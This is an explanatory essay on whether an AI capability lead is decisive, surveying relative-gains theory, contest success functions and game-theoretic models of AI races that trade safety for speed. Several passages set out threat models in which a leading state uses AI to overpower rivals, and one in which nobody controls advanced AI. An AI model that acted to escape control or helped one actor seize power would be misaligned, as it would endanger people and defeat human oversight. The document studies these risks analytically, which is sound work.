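# How Decisive Is an AI Lead? Winner-Take-All Assumptions and the Incentive to Race

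## Relative gains and three meanings of a decisive lead

A capability lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is the gap between two sides' best AI systems, measured in performance or in months. Much writing on US-China rivalry assumes that such a lead is winner-take-all, meaning that whoever reaches some threshold first will dominate everyone else, perhaps permanently. If this is right, states have a strong reason to race and to accept risks they would otherwise avoid. That reason is much weaker if rivals soon catch up and the leader can do little with its head start in the meantime.

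The incentive to race depends on what a lead is worth. Political scientists argued over a general form of that question long before anyone applied it to AI. They debated the importance of relative gains, meaning how much a state gains compared with its rival, as opposed to absolute gains, meaning how much it gains regardless of its rival.

### Refusing a profitable bargain

Suppose two states can sign an agreement that would make both richer, but one much more than the other. If each cares only about its own gain, both sign. Realists, a school of international relations that stresses the absence of any authority above states (a condition they call anarchy), expect the state that gains less to hesitate. Its partner could spend the extra wealth on weapons, and no police force would protect the weaker state if the partner later turned hostile.

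Joseph Grieco gave this argument its best-known form in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), an attack on the "liberal institutionalists", who held that international institutions could help states cooperate despite anarchy. Lieshout (1992) sets out Grieco's position in *Neo-institutional realism* to criticise it. In Grieco's account, states are "defensive positionalists" that want above all to stop others from improving their relative capabilities. Such a state will reject or leave an arrangement if its partners gain more from it, even when its own gains are large.

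Grieco also wrote the idea as a formula. Call a state's own payoff *a* and its rival's payoff *b*. The state's utility is then

U = a − k(b − a)

where *k* measures how sensitive the state is to the gap. Lieshout's example has a state expecting 25 units from a deal and its partner 60, a margin of 35. With k = 0 the state looks only at its own payoff, values the deal at 25 and signs. With k = 1 it subtracts the whole margin, arrives at −10, and would rather have no deal, if no deal is worth zero. The tipping point is 25/35, or about 0.71. Lieshout tries k = 0.7 and gets a utility of 0.5, so the state just barely signs.

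Lieshout meant the example to embarrass Grieco, whose verbal rule was that a state refuses whenever its partner gains more, but under the formula a state with a moderate k accepts many unequal deals. Lieshout also objects that zero is often the wrong baseline. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance however unequal the benefits, because the alternative is worse. Both objections seem sound, but the formula is still usable if one compares the deal with what would happen without it and treats the size of k as an open question.

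A transfer from the better-off state can save the deal. If it hands over *t* units, the payoffs become 25 + t and 60 − t, and the margin shrinks by 2t. At k = 1 the poorer state's utility is now −10 + 3t, so a transfer of 4 is enough to make the deal acceptable. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, therefore argues that relative gains block a deal only if states can neither credibly promise not to use today's gains to extract more later nor divide the gains in a way that preserves their present bargaining power. Fearon complains that defenders of the relative-gains argument never explained when such a division would be impossible. Technology is a plausible case, since a head start in research is harder to divide than money.

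### What sets k

Grieco argues that k is always above zero, even between allies, because international anarchy is permanent. Two replies published in 1991 weaken this claim in different ways.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but that its effect shrinks as more competitors enter. Lieshout's numbers can illustrate why if a third state stays outside the deal and gains nothing. The state that receives 25 falls 35 behind its partner but moves 25 ahead of the outsider. If it weighs both rivals equally, its average shortfall is 5, and at k = 1 it values the deal at 20, compared with −10 when there were only two states. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the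 realist argument. Snidal answered with a further proof that the result does not depend on those assumptions. His finding is least reassuring when only two states are near the front, which is how most writers picture the AI race.

Robert Powell's reply, *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), attributes the concern for relative gains to the constraints states face rather than to their preferences. In his argument, a state need not care about its rival's payoff for its own sake. It worries about the rival's larger gain when the rival could later turn that gain into force against it. When the expected losses from fighting are low enough to make war a real option, the state behaves as Grieco predicts. When those losses would be too high for war to be worth starting, the same state with the same preferences accepts the deal. The political scientist Steven Miller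 explains the logic with an analogy from economics in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024). Economists assume that a firm maximises profit under both monopoly and perfect competition, and they attribute its different behaviour to the difference in the market.

A calculation much simpler than Powell's model shows how this affects k. Suppose the state cares only about what it ends up with. After the deal, its partner is 35 units ahead and can later use that lead to take something from the state by force or threat. If each unit of the lead lets the partner take 0.2 units, the state expects to lose 7 and keep 18, so it signs. If each unit lets the partner take a full unit, the state ends up with −10, so it refuses. In both cases, the state's expected payoff is 25 minus k times 35, which is Grieco's formula, with k as the amount the partner can take per unit of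 its lead. In *Anarchy in international relations theory* (1994), Powell remarks that Grieco's formula can be read as a "reduced form", an equation that gives the result of a deeper process without describing it, though he doubts that Grieco reads it that way.

On this reading, the usefulness of a lead determines k. k rises when a lead is easier to convert into coercion, such as when cheap weapons favour the attacker or the gap lasts long enough to exploit, and falls when the lead is useless or short-lived. k can be positive even without war. In the model in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018), arms also influence how two states settle their disputes, so a stronger rival can negotiate better terms.

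Grieco called Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons states care about relative gains. He may well be right, since a government can want to be first for prestige, and no evidence about the military value of a lead would remove that motive. But arguments for racing are driven mostly by fear of what the winner could do, and Powell's argument gives us a way to investigate that fear.

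### Two games

Whether fear of falling behind leads to a race depends on how the two sides' choices interact. Game theorists describe this by assigning each side a payoff for every combination of choices, and two patterns of payoffs matter most here.

In a **prisoner's dilemma**, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. In a **coordination game**, each side does better by holding back if the other holds back, and by racing if the other races. The table shows one side's payoffs in each game. The prisoner's dilemma numbers are Miller's, and the coordination game numbers are illustrative.

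| Game and own choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: restrain | −1 | −10 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 0 | −5 |
| Coordination game: restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Coordination game: race | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice in both columns (0 beats −1, and −5 beats −10), so both sides race and each gets −5 when it could have had −1. Powell pointed out in a 1994 essay that in a single play of this game, a player's best choice does not depend on what it expects the other to do. Reassurance therefore cannot change either side's choice. In the coordination game, a state will hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same, and will race if it expects its rival to race.

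The size of the payoffs matters even within a prisoner's dilemma. Jervis (1978) showed that cooperation becomes more likely when a side gains little by exploiting the other and loses little by being exploited, and also when mutual restraint brings large benefits or mutual conflict does great harm. Each of these payoffs depends partly on what a lead allows its holder to do.

Concern for relative gains can turn the coordination game into the prisoner's dilemma. In the lower half of the table, a state that races alone gets 3 while its rival gets 0, so its utility under Grieco's formula is 3 + 3k. Mutual restraint leaves no gap, so its utility stays at 4. Once k passes one third, racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint, so racing becomes the better choice in both columns and trust no longer helps. Snidal accepts that concern for relative gains is a good reason to treat anarchy between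 two states as a prisoner's dilemma, but he finds that it matters much less when the underlying payoffs are not already those of a prisoner's dilemma. In this example, too, the game remains a coordination game when k is below one third.

These games are crude. Fearon notes that earlier scholars classified some agreements as prisoner's dilemmas, such as the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, and others as coordination problems, such as air-traffic conventions. He thinks this is misleading because almost every agreement begins with bargaining over terms and then raises a problem of enforcement. Miller's warning is more relevant to AI. People usually hope that repetition will encourage cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Over three rounds of Miller's game, each player loses 3 if both show restraint and 15 if both defect, so players who expect to meet again have a reason to cooperate. But if one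 side can eliminate the other, there may be no second round, and Miller says the game is then no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

### The AI version of the argument

Some writers expect advanced AI to lead to elimination, or something close to it. The systems in question are successors to today's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means AI that can automate most tasks people perform. Superintelligence means AI that surpasses the brightest humans in every domain, or even humanity's combined intelligence.

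In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call the view that the first actor to build superintelligence will overpower all others the "dominance doctrine". In their reconstruction of the argument, AI systems eventually do most of the work of AI research. Progress then depends on the quality of the systems one already has, so the leader improves faster than the follower and even a small gap widens. The leader uses its better AI to develop military technology, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, missile defences that undermine nuclear deterrence, or huge coordinated drone swarms. Finally, it can neutralise its opponents with little harm to itself and stop every other AI programme by threat or by force.

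The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls that end state a **decisive strategic advantage**, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination, though the holder might choose not to use it that way. In the terms of the older debate, this is the extreme case of Powell's argument. The winner can turn its lead into force with almost no loss to itself, k is very high, and no side payment would compensate the loser, because the winner could take it back.

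Amadori and colleagues describe two views that reject parts of the dominance doctrine. Under the "replacement doctrine", AI takes over a large share of human work and may transform economies, but it does not give one state the military means to defeat all the others. Under the "extinction doctrine", AI is as powerful and advances as fast as the dominance doctrine assumes, but nobody will control the result, so finishing first brings no advantage.

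### Three quantities behind one word

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". "Decisive" can mean at least three things here, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

**Contest decisiveness (m)** is how sharply a small lead in performance raises the chance of finishing first. It is a number used in contest success functions, which are formulas that turn rivals' efforts or performance into chances of winning. **Winner's advantage (W)** is how much more the winner gets than the loser, as a share of the value of winning. It is 1 if the winner takes all, and 0.1 if winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 90. **Persistence of a lead** is whether the gap between leader and follower grows or shrinks, and how fast.

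A village sprint shows how the three meanings differ. Two runners finish almost together, and a photograph shows that one won by a centimetre. Contest decisiveness is very high, because a tiny margin settles who wins. The winner's advantage is close to nothing, because the prize is a ribbon, and the lead does not persist, because both runners start level again next year. If the prize were a house, only the winner's advantage would change. If each year's winner started the next race five metres ahead, the one-centimetre win would become a lasting lead, even if the prize were still a ribbon.

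The statements that Amadori and colleagues collect use different meanings of a decisive lead. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that a temporary lead could be "parlayed into a durable advantage", which is a claim about persistence. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors compared a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, which is a claim about the winner's advantage. Neither claim addresses how much a lead of a few months today improves the odds of reaching superintelligence first.

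For a government, the value of racing is the gap between winning and losing multiplied by how much racing raises its chance of winning. Suppose a crash programme would raise that chance from 50 to 60 per cent, and winning is worth 100. If the loser gets nothing, the programme is worth 10. If the loser gets 90, it is worth 1. It is also worth 1 if the loser gets nothing but the contest is so noisy that the same effort raises the chance only to 51 per cent. A programme that costs 5 makes sense only in the first case.

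How decisive a lead is also depends on how long it lasts. Suppose the technology yields 10 a year to whoever has it, and the loser catches up after one year. The winner takes everything in the first year, but over ten years it collects 100 and the loser 90, an advantage of only 0.1 of the winner's total. This calculation fails if the leader can use its one year to shut down the follower's programme for good, because a lead that would have been temporary then becomes permanent.

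## How a small lead changes the odds of winning

The same crash programme might raise a state's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent in one contest but only to 51 per cent in another, solely because the contests differ in decisiveness, m. Suppose the programme puts the state 0.1 ahead of its rival on some scale of performance. Under one standard formula, that lead gives a 60 per cent chance of winning if m is 4, and a 51 per cent chance if m is 0.4.

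### Two formulas

Economists first wrote contest success functions for lobbying, lawsuits and battles. Let x and y be the efforts or performance of two rivals. In the ratio form, which Gordon Tullock used to study lobbying, the first rival's chance of winning is

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative that depends on the difference between the rivals. In this difference form, also called the logistic form, the chance is

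p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(x − y)))

where exp is the exponential function. The table shows the leader's chance for a small lead under each.

| m | Ratio form, 1.1 against 1 | Logistic form, lead of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 52% |
| 3 | 57% | 57% |
| 6 | 64% | 65% |
| 20 | 87% | 88% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The columns nearly agree only because the rivals' performance levels are close to 1. If they were 11 and 10, the ratio column would stay the same, but the logistic leader would be one unit ahead and would win 73 per cent of the time at m = 1 and 99.8 per cent at m = 6. A value of m in the logistic form therefore means little unless the scale used to measure performance is also given, and it is not comparable with a value from the ratio form.

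The forms also differ on when extra effort most increases the chance of winning. In the logistic form, this happens when the rivals are level. At m = 6, a gain of 0.01 in performance adds 1.5 percentage points to the chance of winning if the two are equal, but only about 0.3 points if the side making the gain is already 0.5 ahead. Hirshleifer thought this matched military experience, in which an army gains enormously by going from slightly smaller than the enemy to slightly larger. In the ratio form, extra effort helps a side most while it is still behind, but only if m is above 1. If m is below 1, each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before it, from the start.

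One can also read m as a measure of luck, with a lower m meaning that chance matters more. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) shows how to derive both forms by assuming that each rival's result depends on effort and chance, and that the better result wins. As m approaches zero, the contest becomes a lottery in which effort makes no difference. As m grows without limit, the side with the higher effort becomes certain to win. Economists call that extreme an all-pay auction, because every bidder pays and only the highest gets the prize.

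### When rivals can leave each other alone

Decisiveness affects whether rivals compete at all. Under the ratio form, mutual restraint can never last if each side treats the other's effort as fixed. When neither side makes any effort, their odds are even, and either could win for certain by making a tiny effort. Under the logistic form, a tiny effort only slightly improves a side's odds, so making no effort can be each side's best response when the other makes none.

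In Hirshleifer's example, the prize is worth 100 to each side, effort is measured in the same units as the prize, and the decisiveness, m, is 0.04. If neither side has yet made any effort, one unit raises a side's chance of winning by m/4, or one percentage point. That gain is worth one unit, so neither side benefits from starting. If m were twice as high, the gain would be worth two units, and restraint would break down. If instead m stays at 0.04 but one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100, the first puts in about 66 units of effort and wins 93 per cent of the time. The second does best by making no effort and accepting a 7 per cent chance. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, a later and fuller analysis, finds that the model always has a single equilibrium, which is peace, submission, insurgency or war. It identifies advances in weaponry as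 an important driver of conflict and, less often, of its resolution.

*Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer 1995) models how decisive fighting can become before a system of independent rivals collapses. Each rival divides its resources between production and fighting. The system lasts only if the decisiveness of fighting, m, is low enough to give strongly diminishing returns to fighting, and if incomes stay above the minimum needed to survive. Otherwise it may break down into disorder or a hierarchy.

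*The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) puts the breakdown in Hirshleifer's model at values of m above 1. That threshold applies to the ratio form, where it is demanding, since at m = 1 a side that puts in twice its rival's effort still loses a third of the time. Hausken also found that the result depends on treating each rival as a single actor. If the rivals are groups whose members each decide how much to contribute to the fight, production and fighting can coexist even when m is above 1, although high decisiveness makes the balance easier to upset. States are groups of this kind, so Hirshleifer's threshold is better taken as a warning that decisiveness is destabilizing than as a cutoff for governments.

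### A race in which speed costs safety

In Hirshleifer's model, rivals compete by spending their own resources. In a race for a dangerous technology, they can also compete by cutting back on safety, and everyone shares the resulting risk. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) is the fullest treatment of decisiveness in such a race.

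In the model, two states race to develop a technology. Each starts with a research capability c, drawn at random between 0 and an upper limit μ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is c − s. The logistic formula turns the two performances into chances of winning. The winner deploys the technology, which succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster for both states.

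A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and the technology works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If its rival wins safely, the state gets 1 − η, where η (eta) is what Emery-Xu and colleagues call enmity. When η is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the state as a disaster, and when η is near 0, the state hardly cares who wins. The winner gets η more than the loser, so enmity here is the same as the winner's advantage, W.

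In this model, a state that drops all its precautions gains a lead of 1 over an equally capable and fully safe rival. That lead gives it a 73 per cent chance of winning when m = 1 and makes it nearly certain to win when m = 6.

In the simplest case, two states know they are equally capable. Suppose both choose safety level s, and one considers reducing its safety by a small amount, ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε × m/4. Winning instead of losing is worth ηs to it, because it gets s on average when it wins and (1 − η)s when its rival does.
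- It was going to win half the time anyway, and those wins are now less safe. That costs it ε/2.

Neither state wants to move once the gain equals the cost, which happens at

s = 2 / (mη)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With enmity at 0.9, both states stay fully safe until m reaches about 2.2. Safety falls to 0.37 at m = 6 and to 0.11 at m = 20. They run these risks for nothing, because both cut safety equally and each still wins half the time.

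### When the best performer always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the older model that Emery-Xu and colleagues generalise. Several teams race to build the first AI, and each team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score is certain to win, so luck plays no part. With two teams, the newer model approaches this one as m grows without bound.

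When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety in this limit is its capability lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.9, its safety is about 0.11. If the leader chose 0.3 instead, the laggard could overtake it by dropping its own safety to just under 0.2. The laggard would then expect a payoff of almost 0.2, compared with 0.03 (a tenth of 0.3) if it let the leader win. The leader therefore has to reduce its safety until the laggard gains nothing by overtaking. This happens at about 0.11, where the laggard would have to drop to about 0.01 to win and would expect a payoff of about 0.01 either way.

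The leader wins, with an 89 per cent chance of disaster. To win in complete safety it would need a lead of 0.9.

Luck weakens this effect. The next table shows the chance of disaster in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model when enmity is 0.9 and both states know the size of the lead.

| Lead in capability | m = 1 | m = 6 | m = 20 | Best performer always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 63% | 89% | 100% |
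| 0.1 | 0% | 62% | 86% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 46% | 54% | 44% |

Moving from a noisy contest to a moderately decisive one raises the risk at every size of lead. In the bottom row, the risk then falls, because a state with a large lead is almost sure to win a very decisive contest and so can be more cautious. This is why Emery-Xu and colleagues could prove only a weak result for races in which capabilities are public: the risk is higher when m is unlimited than when it is close to zero. In their simulations of such races, the risk rises sharply with m, then declines mildly once m is above 20. The result is stronger when states know only their own capability, or not even that. In those races, the risk always rises with m unless the risk is zero.

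### What the rivals know about each other

Knowing a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. Two states take fewer safety risks if they learn that the gap between them is wide, and more if they learn that they are nearly even. If each knows only its own capability, the danger comes from weak states, which take risks because they assume they are behind.

In an example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, with capabilities ranging from 0 to 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, the race is safer with public capabilities if m is below about 6, but above that it is safer if each state knows only its own capability. A race is never more dangerous when states do not know even their own capabilities than when they do, because a state that cannot tell whether it is ahead has little reason to gamble.

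The switch at 6 should not be taken as a constant of nature, and in this example the penalty for openness does not keep growing beyond it. The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give the risk for two teams in the limit where the best performer always wins:

| What the teams know | Capabilities from 0 to 1.44 | Capabilities from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 49% | 8% |
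| Both capabilities | 49% | 21% |

Public and private knowledge are equally dangerous with the narrower range, but public knowledge is more than twice as dangerous with the wider one. Under private knowledge, the winner is risky only if both teams are weak, which quickly becomes rare as the range widens. Under public knowledge, the danger comes from teams being close together, which can happen anywhere in the range. Adding competitors can matter as much as changing what teams know. If no team knows its capability, going from two teams to five raises the figure in the first column from 20 to 68 per cent.

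For AI, this means that publishing capability results helps when the path to the goal is uncertain, but may hurt when the path is clear and the leaders are close together. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager observe in a summary of their work that top AI labs regularly published capability results while investing significantly in safety research, contrary to what the older model predicts. They attribute this to uncertainty about the path of development, but low enmity between the labs would also produce the same behaviour, as would a belief that dangerous systems were still far off.

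The historical cases in the 2023 paper have a similar weakness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the bomb would take. It spent heavily on the Manhattan Project, and later went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. This fits a rise in m. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which made losing to Germany worse, and the model predicts that this change alone would reduce caution.

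The missile race of the 1950s better illustrates private information. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States believed it was behind and built quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles, while it had 40 itself. The episode shows how a false belief about a rival can drive a race, though the danger it created was a larger arsenal, not an accident caused by skipping precautions.

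### When the loser can also cause the disaster

Up to this point only the winner's safety has mattered. A state that comes second may still have run dangerous tests along the way, or may deploy its own version afterwards. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by making overall safety a weighted average,

γ × (winner's safety) + (1 − γ) × (loser's safety)

where γ (gamma) runs from 1, the original model, down to 0.5, at which the two count equally.

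Sharing the responsibility makes the race more dangerous. Each state's precautions protect it less but slow it down just as much, so it has less reason to take them. The same problem arises with pollution, where each country bears the full cost of its own cuts but gets only part of the benefit. For example, with capabilities unknown, a range of 1.44, enmity of 0.9 and the best performer always winning, each state chooses a safety of 0.8 if only the winner's safety affects the risk, and 0.44 if both states' safety counts equally. The risk of disaster rises from 20 to 56 per cent.

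When states know their own capability, their response depends on how strong they are. The weakest become more careful, unless enmity is at its maximum, because their choices now matter even if they lose. The moderately strong become the most reckless, and because they are more likely to win, the overall risk still rises. The risk also grew steadily with the loser's share in simulations with public capabilities, at both m = 5 and m = 10.

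In a related extension, states differ in how much they fear a disaster. A cautious state chooses less safety against a reckless rival than against another cautious state, even though its own view of accidents has not changed.

### What m leaves out

Nobody has measured m for AI, and Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that it is hard to quantify. They expect it to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low when researchers must search a wide space of ideas for one that works. By that standard, a race to scale up known methods is more decisive than a race to find a missing idea, and a race can shift from one kind to the other partway through. The model leaves out such shifts because m is fixed. Both states also know m in the model, although Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state may cut corners merely because it thinks its rival believes m to be high. For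 the same reason, they warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could add to the danger. Their example, excitement in the press about language models, is now a poor one because AI has advanced much faster than the experts they cited expected, but states' beliefs about m still affect their behaviour whether or not those beliefs are right.

The more serious limitation for arguments about dominance is that m measures only how predictably effort decides who finishes first. The model ends when the winner puts the technology into use, and the loser's payoff is 1 − η however long it stays behind. With an m of 20 and a lead of 0.1 in performance, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of finishing first whether the loser would copy the winning design within three months or never copy it.

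Decisiveness can still help a lead last, but only if the spoils of one round strengthen the winner for the next, as when a conqueror taxes the land it has taken. Hirshleifer (2000) argued that in such contests one side is likely to end up dominant in the long run unless decisiveness (m) is fairly low.

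## What the winner gets that the loser does not

A state that loses a technology race may still get much of what the winner has. It can copy the technology, buy it, or benefit from its use elsewhere. These are forms of diffusion, the spread of a technology and the knowledge behind it to those who did not invent it. The more the loser gains from diffusion, the smaller the winner's advantage, W, and the less risk is worth taking to finish first.

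### A prize for second place

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the American policy institute RAND, built a simple game around the loser's payoff in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose once, simultaneously, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by cutting back on risk mitigation. Exactly one country reaches AGI first.

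- The first country receives A, and the second receives B, which comes from adopting what the first has developed.
- If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country still finishes first with probability x, which is below 0.5.
- If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. It stands for misuse, loss of control or a war between great powers.

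Suppose the rival holds back. A country that also holds back expects 0.5A + 0.5B, and one that accelerates expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting the first from the second gives the net gain from racing alone:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

The first bracket is how much racing raises the chance of finishing first, and the second is how much better first place is than second. If their product is greater than c, racing is the best response even to a cautious rival, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller than c, caution is the best response to a cautious rival, and the game is a coordination game.

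When the rival accelerates, both countries incur c whether or not the other one also accelerates, so c does not affect its decision. Its gain from racing is then (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is positive whenever first place is better than second. A higher c or B can make restraint possible in this game, but mutual racing also remains stable as long as A exceeds B.

To illustrate the effect diffusion can have, let A be 10, x be 0.3 and c be 1. The table gives one country's expected payoff when the loser gets little (B = 2) and when the loser gets a lot (B = 7).

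| Own choice | B = 2, rival restrains | B = 2, rival races | B = 7, rival restrains | B = 7, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 6.0 | 3.4 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| Race | 6.6 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 7.5 |

With B at 2, racing alone brings an expected gain of 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, which exceeds the loss of 1 from racing, so both countries race. With B at 7, the gain is only 0.6, and a country that trusts its rival will hold back. The danger, the odds and the value of winning are the same in both cases. Behavior switches at B = 5, where W is 0.5. A less decisive contest would have the same effect. If B stays at 2 but x rises to 0.4, the gain from racing alone is 0.8, again less than the loss.

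A country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c. With the same numbers as before, this threshold is 60 per cent when B is 7 and 20 per cent when B is 9. When B is 2, the formula gives 160 per cent, so no amount of trust is enough. Diffusion therefore continues to help after the game has changed, because each rise in B lowers the trust a country needs to cooperate.

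### Returns before the finish

AGI is unlikely to result from a single decision, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly. Each round has some chance of producing AGI, in which case the payoffs above apply. Otherwise, both countries collect an interim return from ordinary progress.

Let n be the number of rounds that pass, on average, before the round in which AGI arrives, and let d be the extra interim return per round from accelerating alone. If each country picks one pace and keeps to it, mutual restraint is stable when

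(0.5 − x)(A − B) + nd < c

With a 10 per cent chance of AGI per round, n is 9. In the example with B at 7, an extra return of only 0.05 per round is enough to make restraint unstable, because 0.6 + (9 × 0.05) is 1.05, which is more than 1. Abraham and colleagues point out that interim returns can support cooperation if the baseline pace brings higher returns. For AI the opposite seems more likely, since better models bring revenue and military uses long before AGI. A state might race for these interim returns even if the winner would gain little more from AGI than the loser.

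Cooperation is easier if each country can respond to what the other does. Suppose each will accelerate permanently once the other does. Accelerating first then gives a country a head start of one round. If interim returns are equal, this threat makes restraint stable even with B at 2, provided the chance of AGI in any one round is below 62.5 per cent. But the threat works only if each country can find out what the other is doing and react within one round.

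Repetition has the opposite effect in another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). It starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each side sabotages the other. Repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike and the prospect of "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs all make this rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. Wonder weapons amount to a lower B, so their effect fits the RAND game above. The finding on repetition suggests that repeated play helps only if the threats available to each side deter more than they provoke.

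### When the rival is already racing

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) argues that even an enormous shared danger will not stop a race that has already begun. In Tan's model, the leader invests I to deploy AGI. With probability π the system is safe and produces a value V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise both sides suffer a disaster of size D.

- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
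- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better when V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Suppose I is 1, π is 0.5 and the follower gets nothing. States then deploy when V is above 2. If D is 10, deployment is worth its risks to the leader only when V is above 12. Between 2 and 12, both states would rather lead than follow, even though the leader expects a loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Raising D to 100 moves the upper limit to 102 and leaves the lower limit at 2.

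A larger share for the follower raises the lower limit, which reaches 10 when S is 0.4. At equal shares, the motive to deploy first disappears. With D at 10, the follower would need a share of about 45 per cent for deployment to be delayed until it benefits the two sides together, which corresponds to a W of about 0.17. Tan suggests securing such a share through a windfall clause, an advance commitment to share the profits of AGI. A winner powerful enough to dominate everyone could break that commitment. Diffusion is more reliable in this respect because it does not depend entirely on the winner's consent.

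The cancellation that Tan presents as a challenge to the RAND game also occurs in that game, where c drops out once the rival accelerates. The two models differ only in their starting point. Tan assumes the rival will deploy, and so never compares leading with both sides waiting. If one side's restraint would keep the other from deploying, D matters again. The argument is therefore good evidence that a race is hard to leave, but much weaker evidence that fear of disaster cannot prevent one.

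Tan also identifies a motive to race that remains even when the prize is shared. If a state believes that its own system would be safer than its rival's, the disaster terms no longer cancel, and a larger D becomes a reason to hurry. For example, with V and D at 10, I at 1 and equal shares, a state might put the chance of a safe system at 60 per cent if it leads and 50 per cent if its rival does. It then expects −2 from leading and −2.5 from following, so it leads. Both states can believe at the same time that their own system would be safer.

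### Four strategic worlds

In the RAND game, both countries lose c if either accelerates, even when the cautious one finishes first. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. In their model, the risk depends instead on the winner's precautions, as in the safety races of Armstrong and Emery-Xu.

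Each state either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which makes it faster but carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C to both sides, where C can be greater than 1. The logistic formula gives the odds of winning. Its noise term σ equals 1/m, where m is the decisiveness of the contest, so a noise of 0.1 corresponds to a decisiveness of 10.

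Take two equally capable states, with W at 1 and noise at 0.1. If both pause, each wins half the time and expects 0.5. If one of them races instead, its chance of winning rises to about 82 per cent, and it expects

0.8176 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

This equals 0.5 when C is about 1.6. Above that, neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause.

Now suppose an equally matched rival is racing. A state that also races has an expected payoff of 0.425 − 0.15C. A state that pauses wins only 18 per cent of the time, but those wins are safe, and its expected payoff is 0.1824 − 0.1226C. Pausing is better only if C is above about 8.9, which means the state must think catastrophe is almost nine times as bad as a safe win is good.

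The next table repeats the calculation for other values of W and σ.

| W | Noise (σ) | Mutual pausing is stable | Mutual racing is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | if C is above 1.6 | if C is below 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | if C is above 0.8 | if C is below 5.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | always | if C is below 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | always | never |
| 1 | 0.2 | if C is above 0.8 | if C is below 2.2 |

Roussel and colleagues call the states' situation **Preemption** when only racing is stable, **Trust** when both racing and pausing are stable, which makes it a coordination game, and **Safe Harmony** when only pausing is stable. With C at 1.2, the situation is Preemption if the winner takes all, but Trust if the loser keeps 30 per cent. With W at 0.3, mutual pausing is stable even if catastrophe does no harm beyond the loss of the prize.

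The thresholds depend on the assumed 15 per cent risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk, with a correspondingly smaller gain in speed, the two figures in the top row would be 2.9 and 5.2.

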